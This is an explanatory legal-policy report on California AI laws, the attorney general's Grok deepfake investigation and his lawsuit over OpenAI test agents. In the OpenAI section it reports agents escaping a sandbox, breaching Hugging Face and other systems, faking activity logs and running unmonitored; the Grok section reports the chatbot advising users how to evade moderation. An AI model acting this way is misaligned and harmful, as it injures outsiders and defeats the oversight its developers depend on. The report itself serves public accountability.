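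SB 53's penalty section has two other gaps. It doesn't mention injunctions, and it mentions only large developers, even though smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report incidents. The attorney general could try to use the UCL's unlawful prong to fill both gaps, but there is no known ruling on whether SB 53 allows this.

Critics have called the penalties weak. Fortune (2025) cited the AI policy expert Miles Brundage, who compared them unfavorably with those in the European Union's AI Act. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Under the European law, makers of general-purpose models can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 penalties can accumulate across violations, but the statute does not explain how to count violations. If a company ignored its framework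 for a year, a court might count one violation or many.

#### SB 942 and labels on AI-generated media

SB 942 has changed more than any other law in the table. The legislature passed it in 2024 and amended it in 2025 with AB 853, which postponed its start from January to August 2026 to match the timetable of the European AI Act, according to the National Law Review. Less than two months after SB 942 took effect, Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote the law again and applied immediately.

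The original law required companies to offer users a visible label and to embed a hidden one. SB 1000 dropped the visible label requirement. The legislature explained in its findings that conflicts between visible and hidden information damage trust in where content came from and in the authenticity of any person or institution it shows. The hidden label must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and it must be extremely difficult to remove. Companies must also offer a free tool that reads the label. The law exempts text.

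SB 1000 also extended the law to systems with a million or fewer monthly users, which SB 942 had not covered. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), has no user threshold, so a small startup with a public image generator now has to comply.

The new text also requires the attorney general to set up a channel for reports from AI developers. Suppose a developer learns that a licensee of its image generator has disabled the hidden labels. The developer has 72 hours to end the license or send the licensee a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither, the developer must report it to the attorney general. Developers don't have to monitor their licensees, so the attorney general will hear only about cases that developers discover.

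The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that failed to comply for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted only days, and far more if it also counted images. Assistive technology for disabled people is exempt until 2029, and a company that falsely presents its system as such technology faces a $50,000 penalty. SB 1000 also ends any lawsuit filed before it took effect if the lawsuit is over conduct that the law made legal.

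The law extends to more companies in stages. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect information about where content came from, show it to users, and not knowingly remove it. AB 2713, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000, adjusted these duties and exempts platforms from handling data that doesn't follow widely adopted technical standards (CalMatters, 2026). Websites that host AI models for download will no longer be able to knowingly offer systems that lack the hidden labels, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The law will cover makers of cameras and recorders in 2028.

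#### AB 2013 and training data

AB 2013 requires developers to post a general description of the data they used to train a generative AI system. The description must cover the sources or owners of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. It must also state whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data and whether some of it was synthetic (computer-generated). The law covers systems released as far back as 1 January 2022, except security tools, aircraft systems and some national security work.

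The legislature asked for a "high-level summary", which may matter as much as the missing penalty. A developer could write that it used "publicly available internet data" and claim to have complied. To prove a violation, the attorney general would first have to persuade a judge that the law requires more detail.

#### AB 489 and chatbots posing as clinicians

California has long banned people from using titles such as "M.D." without the right license. AB 489 extends these bans to AI systems and their advertising, which may not use words, letters or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the care. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation.

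The board that licenses the profession, such as the Medical Board for doctors, handles enforcement. California DOJ lawyers represent many of these boards, so the attorney general's staff may handle such cases for them. The attorney general would also have a strong UCL case against a company whose chatbot claimed to be a licensed therapist, since the claim is both unlawful and likely to deceive.

#### AB 325 and pricing algorithms

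AB 325 amends the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust law, to cover algorithmic pricing, according to the privacy group EPIC's summary of the 2025 session. The typical worry is that competing landlords could raise rents without speaking to each other if they all gave their rent data to the same software company and followed its recommendations.

AB 325 applies to any method of influencing prices, with or without AI, that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such a tool as part of a price-fixing agreement and coercing another business into adopting the tool's prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts suggesting that the businesses did not act independently. The penalties in the table come from a companion law, SB 763, which raised fines for antitrust violations generally.

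### SB 813 and the other laws of autumn 2026

SB 813 gives the attorney general no role, although he was central to the bill when Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it. The attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI systems as safe, and companies with certified systems would have had civil immunity for harm they caused, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). He would also have written regulations for the certifiers and charged them fees.

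Lawmakers dismantled the plan in stages. They first reduced the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that they then moved the job of choosing certifiers to a new state commission, on which the attorney general or a deputy would have had a seat. The final version dropped the commission too. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the Senate passed an earlier version 31–7 in January 2026. On 30 August the Assembly passed the final version 67–6 and the Senate accepted it with no votes against. Newsom signed it on 9 September.

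As enacted, SB 813 puts the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, in charge of designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any AI company to hire one of these auditors or undergo an audit.

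The law could still affect the attorney general's cases. In a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm, an audit that followed the state's standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A company could therefore show a judge its clean audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the attorney general would need someone to explain what the auditors had missed.

A companion law, AB 1405, does give the attorney general a small role. It requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). If an auditor breaks the rules, the Government Operations Agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority, according to CalMatters' bill summary. OpenAI supported both laws.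 The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would be setting its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

Newsom signed many other AI bills that month. One prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire workers, and another requires developers of clinical decision tools to take reasonable steps against bias, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The employment law, SB 947, also bans employers from using software to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against those workers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

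WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that only one of the new laws, SB 1119 on children's use of companion chatbots, gives private individuals a right to sue. The others leave enforcement to state agencies, the attorney general or both. If those offices lack the staff to bring cases, companies may have little reason to fear the laws.

### Who shares the work

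SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Few events will qualify. The theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if someone is hurt. Deception counts if a model tricks its developer to get around monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in this way or done enormous damage.

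Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but the attorney general is the one who can sue. The office may pass the reports to "appropriate state agencies", which presumably include California DOJ, but it doesn't have to. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. Whistleblowers can inform the attorney general separately, since SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to him. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue on their own behalf. Starting on 1 January 2027, both offices must publish yearly reports with anonymized information about what they have received.

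The California Privacy Protection Agency shares enforcement of the state's main privacy law with the attorney general. The agency, which voters created in 2020, can fine companies without going to court, while the attorney general has to file a lawsuit. Either way, the maximum penalty is about $2,700 per violation, or about $8,000 if the violation was intentional or involved a child's data. If the attorney general wants to take over a case, the agency must pause its own work on it. But once the agency has issued a decision against a company, he can't sue over the same violation.

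The privacy agency can also write rules, and has already written some for AI. Businesses that use automated systems to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with its requirements on notices and opt-outs. The Civil Rights Department, which takes most complaints about discrimination at work, has had regulations on automated hiring tools in force since October 2025. So other agencies are doing much of the detailed AI regulation that readers might expect from the name of Bonta's program.

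Every district attorney and the city attorneys of the largest cities can also sue under the UCL, without the attorney general's permission. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court ruled that a district attorney can seek penalties for violations anywhere in the state. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used the UCL to sue the operators of 16 websites that turned photographs of real people into fake nudes.

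Only the attorney general can seek the penalty in SB 53, but a district attorney might try to base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53 and seek $2,500 per violation instead. The company would argue that the legislature wanted a single enforcer for the most advanced models. Such a case would be complicated, so few county offices are likely to try.

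## What has the office done about sexualized images made by Grok?

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January 2026, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later, and said in February that the two sides were still talking. He has announced nothing since, and as of early December 2026 there is no public record of a California lawsuit, settlement or subpoena over the images. Virginia and Oregon have become the first states to sue.

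The company's name changed during the case. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). Bonta's letter and press releases use the name xAI.

### What Grok was producing

Grok has its own account on X, Musk's social network. A user could tag that account under someone's photo with an instruction such as "Remove her clothes", and Grok would reply publicly with the edited picture. Only paying subscribers could do this at first, but xAI opened image generation to all X users in December 2025, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. One woman now suing the company says she posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had published a new image made from it.

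Many of the pictures showed women, and sometimes minors, in bikinis or underwear. The California Department of Justice also cited reports that Grok had produced photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity.

Bonta's office used an analysis by AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, of about 20,000 images that Grok generated between Christmas and New Year's. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and AI Forensics judged that about 2% of all the images showed people who looked 18 or younger.

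The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images on X, including 23,000 of children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days, but the center's own report gave it as 11, starting on 29 December. The center classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million that Grok had posted in that time. The estimate for children is therefore based on only about 100 images in the sample.

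Neither figure is a count of illegal images. The center treated pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, and most of those would be lawful under the statutes Bonta cited. But the center's estimate leaves out images users made privately. Another plaintiff in the case KQED covered says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her from photos taken when she was a minor, and those never appeared on X.

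### The investigation and the letter

Bonta said he would look into whether and how xAI had broken the law. CyberScoop's *California AG launches investigation into X's sexualized deepfakes* reported that the inquiry focused on Grok's "spicy mode", which generates explicit content and which xAI promoted as a selling point. That is a sensible place to start, because it is harder for a company to blame its users when it built and advertised a feature for explicit pictures than when they trick a general image tool into undressing someone.

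The letter of 16 January demanded that xAI stop:

- creating, disclosing or publicizing sexually explicit digital images of people who had not consented or who were minors at the time;
- facilitating such conduct by others, or aiding and abetting it;
- creating or helping to spread any image, including an AI-generated one, of someone who is or appears to be under 18 in real or simulated sexual conduct.

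Bonta gave the company five days, until about 21 January, to confirm what it was doing about the problem. He cited the civil statute on sexual deepfakes that AB 621 had just amended, the criminal laws on sexual images of minors, a criminal law on distributing intimate images without consent, and the UCL.

The letter describes xAI as both the maker of the images and the supplier of a tool. In a passage quoted by CalMatters (2026), Bonta cited examples of "xAI taking ordinary, clothed images of women and children" and also of xAI allowing users to undress people. He had good reason to use both descriptions, because it is unclear which one a court would accept.

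His office was less consistent about how certain it was. In the press release, it called the company's practices a violation of California's civil laws, but Bonta's statement there called the material "potentially illegal", which is more appropriate two days into an investigation. In that week's newsletter, Bonta described the letter as "ordering" xAI to halt, which only a court could do.

### AB 621 and images made on request

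Since 2020, California has let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The original law covered anyone who made and shared such an image, or who knowingly shared one that someone else made. A company that only supplied the software was hard to sue under that law.

AB 621, which took effect on 1 January 2026, extends liability to those who knowingly facilitate this conduct or recklessly aid or abet it. It also allows public prosecutors, including the attorney general, to sue for penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The $25,000 maximum is ten times the UCL's and would come to $250 million for 10,000 violations.

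The state's case is probably strongest for the pictures that Grok itself posted on X. xAI's model made them and xAI's account published them, so the attorney general could argue that the company created and disclosed them, without needing the new language about helping others. xAI would reply that no employee saw the pictures or chose to post them, and that the user who requested them, not the company, intended the result. But the company designed the system to post automatically. The law also applies if a defendant should have known that the person pictured had not consented, and a stranger's request to undress a woman in her own holiday photo is a fairly clear sign that she had not.

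Images made in Grok's separate app or on its website are a better test of AB 621, because the user receives the picture and decides whether to share it. California would therefore have to show that xAI knowingly or recklessly helped. Virginia's complaint suggests what evidence it might use. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage. The complaint also alleges that most other major developers had built their products to refuse sexualized images. If xAI knew how its competitors prevented the problem and chose not to do so itself, it would look more reckless than if it had no example to follow.

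The cease-and-desist letter also helps the state on this point, because xAI can't easily claim to have been unaware of the problem after 16 January, whatever it knew in December.

AB 621 still leaves some large gaps:

- **Clothing.** The statute covers nudity and sexual conduct. A picture that puts a woman in a bikini without her consent may be humiliating, but it probably falls outside the law.
- **Dates.** Images from the last week of December predate AB 621, so the older and narrower version of the law applies to them. That includes most of the sample that Bonta's office cited.
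- **Purpose.** AB 621 has tougher provisions for a "deepfake pornography service", but these target services whose main purpose is making such material. Grok is a general chatbot, and xAI would have a good argument that they don't apply.

The attorney general could use the UCL to pursue some conduct that AB 621 doesn't cover, for example by arguing that xAI misled the public about its safeguards.

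xAI might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. It would be a strong defense if users had made the pictures elsewhere and uploaded them to X. It is weaker here because Grok generated the pictures, although a user supplied the photo and the instruction. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI output.

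### Sexual images of minors and the other criminal law

California's laws on child sexual abuse material make it a crime to produce, distribute or possess images of a minor engaging in or simulating sexual conduct. In *People v. Gerber* (2011), an appeals court overturned a man's convictions for possessing pornographic pictures in which he had put his daughter's face on adult women's bodies, because she had not taken part in any sexual conduct. Legislation that took effect in January 2025 extended the laws to digitally altered and AI-generated material.

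The US Constitution limits that extension. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that only appeared to show minors, because making them harmed no real child. The government can still ban such images if they are obscene, and the court did not rule on altered photos of identifiable children. California would therefore have a stronger legal case over Grok's edits of real children's photos than over pictures of children who don't exist.

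The definition of sexual conduct includes displaying a minor's genital or pubic area to arouse the viewer. An appeals court held in *People v. Kongs* (1994) that the child need not be nude. But showing a child in a swimsuit is not enough on its own, so prosecutors would have to review the images one at a time.

Knowledge is the hardest thing to prove against a company, because these crimes must be committed knowingly and Grok can produce and post an image in seconds without anyone at xAI looking at it. A user who asks for such an image is much easier to prosecute. Prosecutors could charge the company if they found that managers knew what Grok was making and let it continue, but there is no public sign that Bonta has opened a criminal case. He could instead cite these laws in a civil suit under the UCL, where the standard of proof is lower, though he would still have to establish each element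 of the crime.

The other criminal law in the letter is hard to apply to images that Grok posts. It covers realistic fakes that show intimate body parts or sexual acts, if the person depicted suffers serious distress and the distributor should have expected it. A reasonable person must also be likely to believe the image is authentic. When Grok posts a picture under a request to make it, most people who see both will know the picture is fake. It could fool people if someone copies it elsewhere, but then somebody other than xAI is distributing it.

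### What xAI did and how it has defended itself

xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers on 8 January, six days before Bonta announced his investigation, so he can't take credit for that step. In mid-January it went further and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said it stopped users from generating such images "where it's illegal". Bonta acknowledged in his letter that the company had taken steps. Several governments were pressing xAI at the time, and it is impossible to tell how much difference California made.

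On paper, the ban on bikini edits went further than AB 621, which covers only nudity and sexual conduct. Blocking by location is a weaker protection. xAI has not published a list of places where it considers the images illegal, so it is unclear how it treats California. A block based on the user's location also would not protect a Californian if someone in a state with looser laws edited their photo.

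The safeguards did not work reliably. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even after users warned it that the subjects had not consented. In April, NBC News found it publicly generating sexualized images of actors and pop stars, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Virginia alleges that users could avoid the January restrictions by using Grok's app or website. Its investigators also found that Grok would tell users which words to leave out to avoid triggering moderation, according to Claims Journal.

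No legal reply from xAI to Bonta's letter is public. The company is challenging AB 2013, California's law on training data, but is not known to have filed a challenge to this investigation. Its arguments have to be inferred from its statements and from other cases.

The company mainly blames users. In November it said people who made the material had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It also said it had promptly tightened its protections, and it is suing at least two people it says misused Grok. Blaming users is reasonable when they relied on elaborate tricks, but it doesn't explain the early January images, which people got by typing a few plain words under a photo.

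Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His claim doesn't contradict the estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children, because that figure includes images of children in underwear or swimwear. An image can also be illegal without showing a naked child.

Two of the company's arguments in private lawsuits would probably not help it much against California. In the San José case, it cites a clause in X's terms of service to seek a transfer to Texas. Bonta would be suing on behalf of the state, which never agreed to those terms. In Britain, where a member of Parliament is suing over sexualized images of herself, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's privacy. California's deepfake statute applies whether or not viewers are fooled, and a disclaimer that the person took no part is not a defense.

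### Bonta's position in February and the silence since

When Reuters interviewed Bonta on 17 February, his office was talking to xAI and still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. The five-day deadline had passed almost four weeks earlier, so any answer the company had given evidently had not satisfied him. He said that stopping now "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did". He also said xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content.

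Bonta's point about past conduct is legally sound, since a court can impose penalties for violations that have ended. His complaint about subscribers is harder to assess because Reuters did not report whether he meant sexual images of real people or of fictional adults, and images of fictional adults are generally legal.

The public record since then is thin:

| Date in 2026 | What is known | Source |
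|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Bonta says talks with xAI continue | Reuters |
| 23 April | A news report describes California's investigation as ongoing | Reuters |
| 4 August | SpaceX reports setting aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs | Swift |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue; California does not | Claims Journal |

The August figure gives little information about California. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, described a long list of disputes, including patent and privacy cases, but gave no separate amount for Grok's images.

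Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, wrote in November that there had been no update on Bonta's investigation since January. That overlooks the February interview, but he is right that the office has announced no new step since its letter of 16 January.

Bonta may still be pursuing the case despite his silence. Attorneys general often investigate for a year or more without comment, as Becerra did with Facebook. Bonta might also be negotiating a settlement. But his office publicized its subpoena to OpenAI in September, so it might well have announced one to xAI too.

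A lack of evidence probably isn't what has kept Bonta from suing. Both state lawsuits draw heavily on published news reports, Rankin noted, and rely on consumer protection laws much like California's. A state also doesn't need a large technical staff to file such a case. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two states hired the law firm of a former New Jersey attorney general. The UCL allows four years to sue, so Bonta has until late 2029 to sue over the earliest of these images.

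## Why did the attorney general sue OpenAI?

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the company disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a security test. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them without proper safeguards, and misled the public about its precautions. He brought the suit under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law. OpenAI says Bonta is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

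By then Bonta's office had been dealing with OpenAI for about two and a half years over a different matter, its plan to restructure. The office had a say in that plan because a charity controls OpenAI.

### The charity behind OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, which later set up a for-profit business to raise money. Under state law, California's attorney general has the main responsibility for protecting charities' assets and making sure they keep to their stated purpose. This includes charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan too.

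OpenAI's first recapitalization plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but the company dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. That October, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had spent a year and a half investigating the original plan and then the revised one, and had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

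The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

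The concessions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page agreement dated 27 October 2025. In return for Bonta's promise not to object to the restructuring, OpenAI agreed that:

- the foundation would keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares;
- on safety and security issues, the company's board would consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders;
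- the foundation's Safety and Security Committee would have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and could halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed it;
- the committee's chair would not sit on the company's board;
- OpenAI would keep taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI;
- senior company staff would be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

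The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's control or mission, or to move either headquarters out of California. He can hire outside experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. This is a cheap way to get expertise, but he can't use it to review a model or a security failure.

Most of these commitments are about who makes safety decisions and what they may take into account. None sets a standard for testing models safely. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to tell the attorney general about security incidents, and it sets no penalty for breaking a commitment. It refers to halting a model's release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased OpenAI models. However, the committee's remit includes "model development", so the committee could presumably have stepped in during testing.

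CalMatters reported at the time that important questions about the safeguards were unanswered. Eleven months later, Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring, found mixed results. According to its *Update* (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the group found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI also had not yet named a second director to serve only on the foundation's board, which it had agreed to do within a year. The group is not neutral, but anyone can check whether OpenAI has named the director.

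### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models by running them as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

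About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board where they could communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They copied private code and stole internal credentials. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The known damage was fairly small for an attack of that size.

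The warnings beforehand are more awkward for OpenAI than the damage. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and other reports:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents begin communicating on the message board; OpenAI staff notice it that month but miss its significance |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the test, but advise that stopping it is "not required" |
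| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face discloses an attack and reports it to law enforcement; OpenAI then realizes that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its main safeguards, automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

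OpenAI let two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and they published their findings in late August. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the nonprofits could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said this left an "open question of what OpenAI knew and when". Unlike invited researchers, who have to accept the company's terms, an attorney general can demand an answer.

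### Seven weeks from subpoena to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in the first week of September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarizing a POLITICO report. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November.

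The attorney general alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he says the company responded with a "smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. He also alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

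*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), by contrast, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company had engaged "constructively" with the office and would continue to. It is hard to tell who is right without seeing the subpoena and the letters that followed. Companies usually negotiate over a subpoena before answering it, so slow answers are not necessarily obstruction, but sending an investigator material that is already public is a poor way to begin.

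Bonta waited only seven weeks before suing. He could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena instead, as his predecessor eventually did with Facebook. But a lawsuit gives him more ways to gather evidence, such as questioning employees under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. This may be part of why he moved quickly. He wrote in the complaint that the extent of OpenAI's violations is "unknown" because of its lack of transparency, so he evidently expects to learn more as the case proceeds.

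The complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name: Senior Assistant Attorney General Nicklas Akers, two supervising deputies and five deputies. None has a title connected with AI, and the opening pages do not mention the program that Bonta described to Reuters. Akers and one of the supervisors, Stacey Schesser, have long worked on consumer protection and privacy cases. The suit looks like the work of the office's regular consumer lawyers, which is consistent with the office's job notices, though technologists may have helped without signing.

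### What Bonta alleges

The attorney general's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and sometimes deceived people or did damage to complete a task, but ran them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. He also alleges that when OpenAI trains and experiments with models, it deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards used in its public products. There can be good reasons for this, since testers may need a model not to refuse if they want to learn what it can do. But the sandbox and monitoring then have to work, because little else protects outsiders.

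Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He may find that hard to prove, but he doesn't strictly need to. The decision to resume testing on 7 July, three days after agents crashed a server, is better evidence for him than any general description of the culture.

The second group of allegations is about deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control with constant oversight, while it was failing to follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies one of those policies as the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main document on managing dangerous capabilities. Bonta alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that the framework calls for. The company's admission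 about its monitors should support this allegation.

Besides the Hugging Face attack, Bonta alleges similar attacks on databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

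The 80 incidents may not all have been attacks. In the complaint, Bonta refers to losses of control, but in the California Department of Justice's newsletter a week later, he called them "cyber incidents". An agent that leaves its sandbox and does nothing else has escaped control without attacking anyone. Bonta says OpenAI has withheld details including how many of the 80 incidents harmed outsiders, which is one of the most important facts in the case.

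The gap between 80 and 27 is suggestive but doesn't prove deception by itself. No law requires a company to publish every failed test. Withholding failed tests becomes a legal problem if it makes something else the company said misleading, such as a claim that its sandboxes were secure.

### The unfair competition and nuisance claims

The UCL claim is the more conventional of the two, and its deception part depends on whether OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. OpenAI will probably argue that a framework describes goals, not guarantees, or that its promises about safeguards applied only to the products it sells. The exact wording matters a lot because a company takes on much less legal risk by saying "we aim to monitor our models" than by saying "we monitor our models".

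Bonta can also argue that testing dangerous models carelessly is an unfair practice, regardless of what OpenAI said about its testing. This would be a newer use of the UCL, since most UCL cases are about how a business treats its customers or competitors, and the people at risk here may never have dealt with OpenAI.

The public nuisance claim fits OpenAI better in one way than it fit the lead paint companies in *ConAgra*. Those companies sold their product for others to use, but OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no customer's decision came between its conduct and the attack.

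The harder question is whether OpenAI interfered with a right that the public shares, since the July attack mainly hurt one company, which could bring its own lawsuit. Bonta argues that the danger extends much further. He told reporters that without safeguards, the models threaten "anything connected to the internet" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A judge may share this concern but still doubt that a risk to unnamed people is already a nuisance. The other incidents therefore matter, because a pattern of attacks on public websites and health records looks more like harm to a community than a single break-in does.

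Bonta did not accuse OpenAI of criminal hacking. California's computer crime law generally applies to people who knowingly break into a system, and there is no public evidence that anyone at the company told the agents to attack.

### Why not SB 53 or the 2025 agreement?

The caption of the complaint cites two laws, the UCL and the section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models, or the law on supervising charities. News reports of the suit do not mention claims under either of them, or for breach of the 2025 memorandum. Any of the three could still support the UCL claim, because a UCL claim can rest on a violation of another law.

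The legislature had companies like OpenAI in mind when it passed SB 53, but few incidents are reportable under the law. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Bonta would have had trouble penalizing OpenAI for failing to report a hack that state officials had said was not reportable.

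Snow's answer may not be final, because he gave it about two weeks before METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A prosecutor could argue that hundreds of agents hiding a cyberattack met SB 53's test for deception, which requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, though OpenAI could reply that nobody was in danger of dying.

Bonta could also have tried to penalize OpenAI for breaking its own safety framework, but the company has two, and SB 53 enforces only the newer one. OpenAI published this Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework applies to models used inside the company, while the newer framework largely covers models released to the public. If that description is right, OpenAI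 could have broken the stricter framework in July without breaking the one that SB 53 enforces. Bonta might answer that SB 53 also requires a framework to address internal use, but he would then be challenging what the framework omits rather than a breach of its terms.

The UCL avoids this problem. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework but didn't, the statement may be deceptive regardless of which document the company designated for SB 53. The UCL and nuisance law also clearly allow injunctions, while SB 53 might not.

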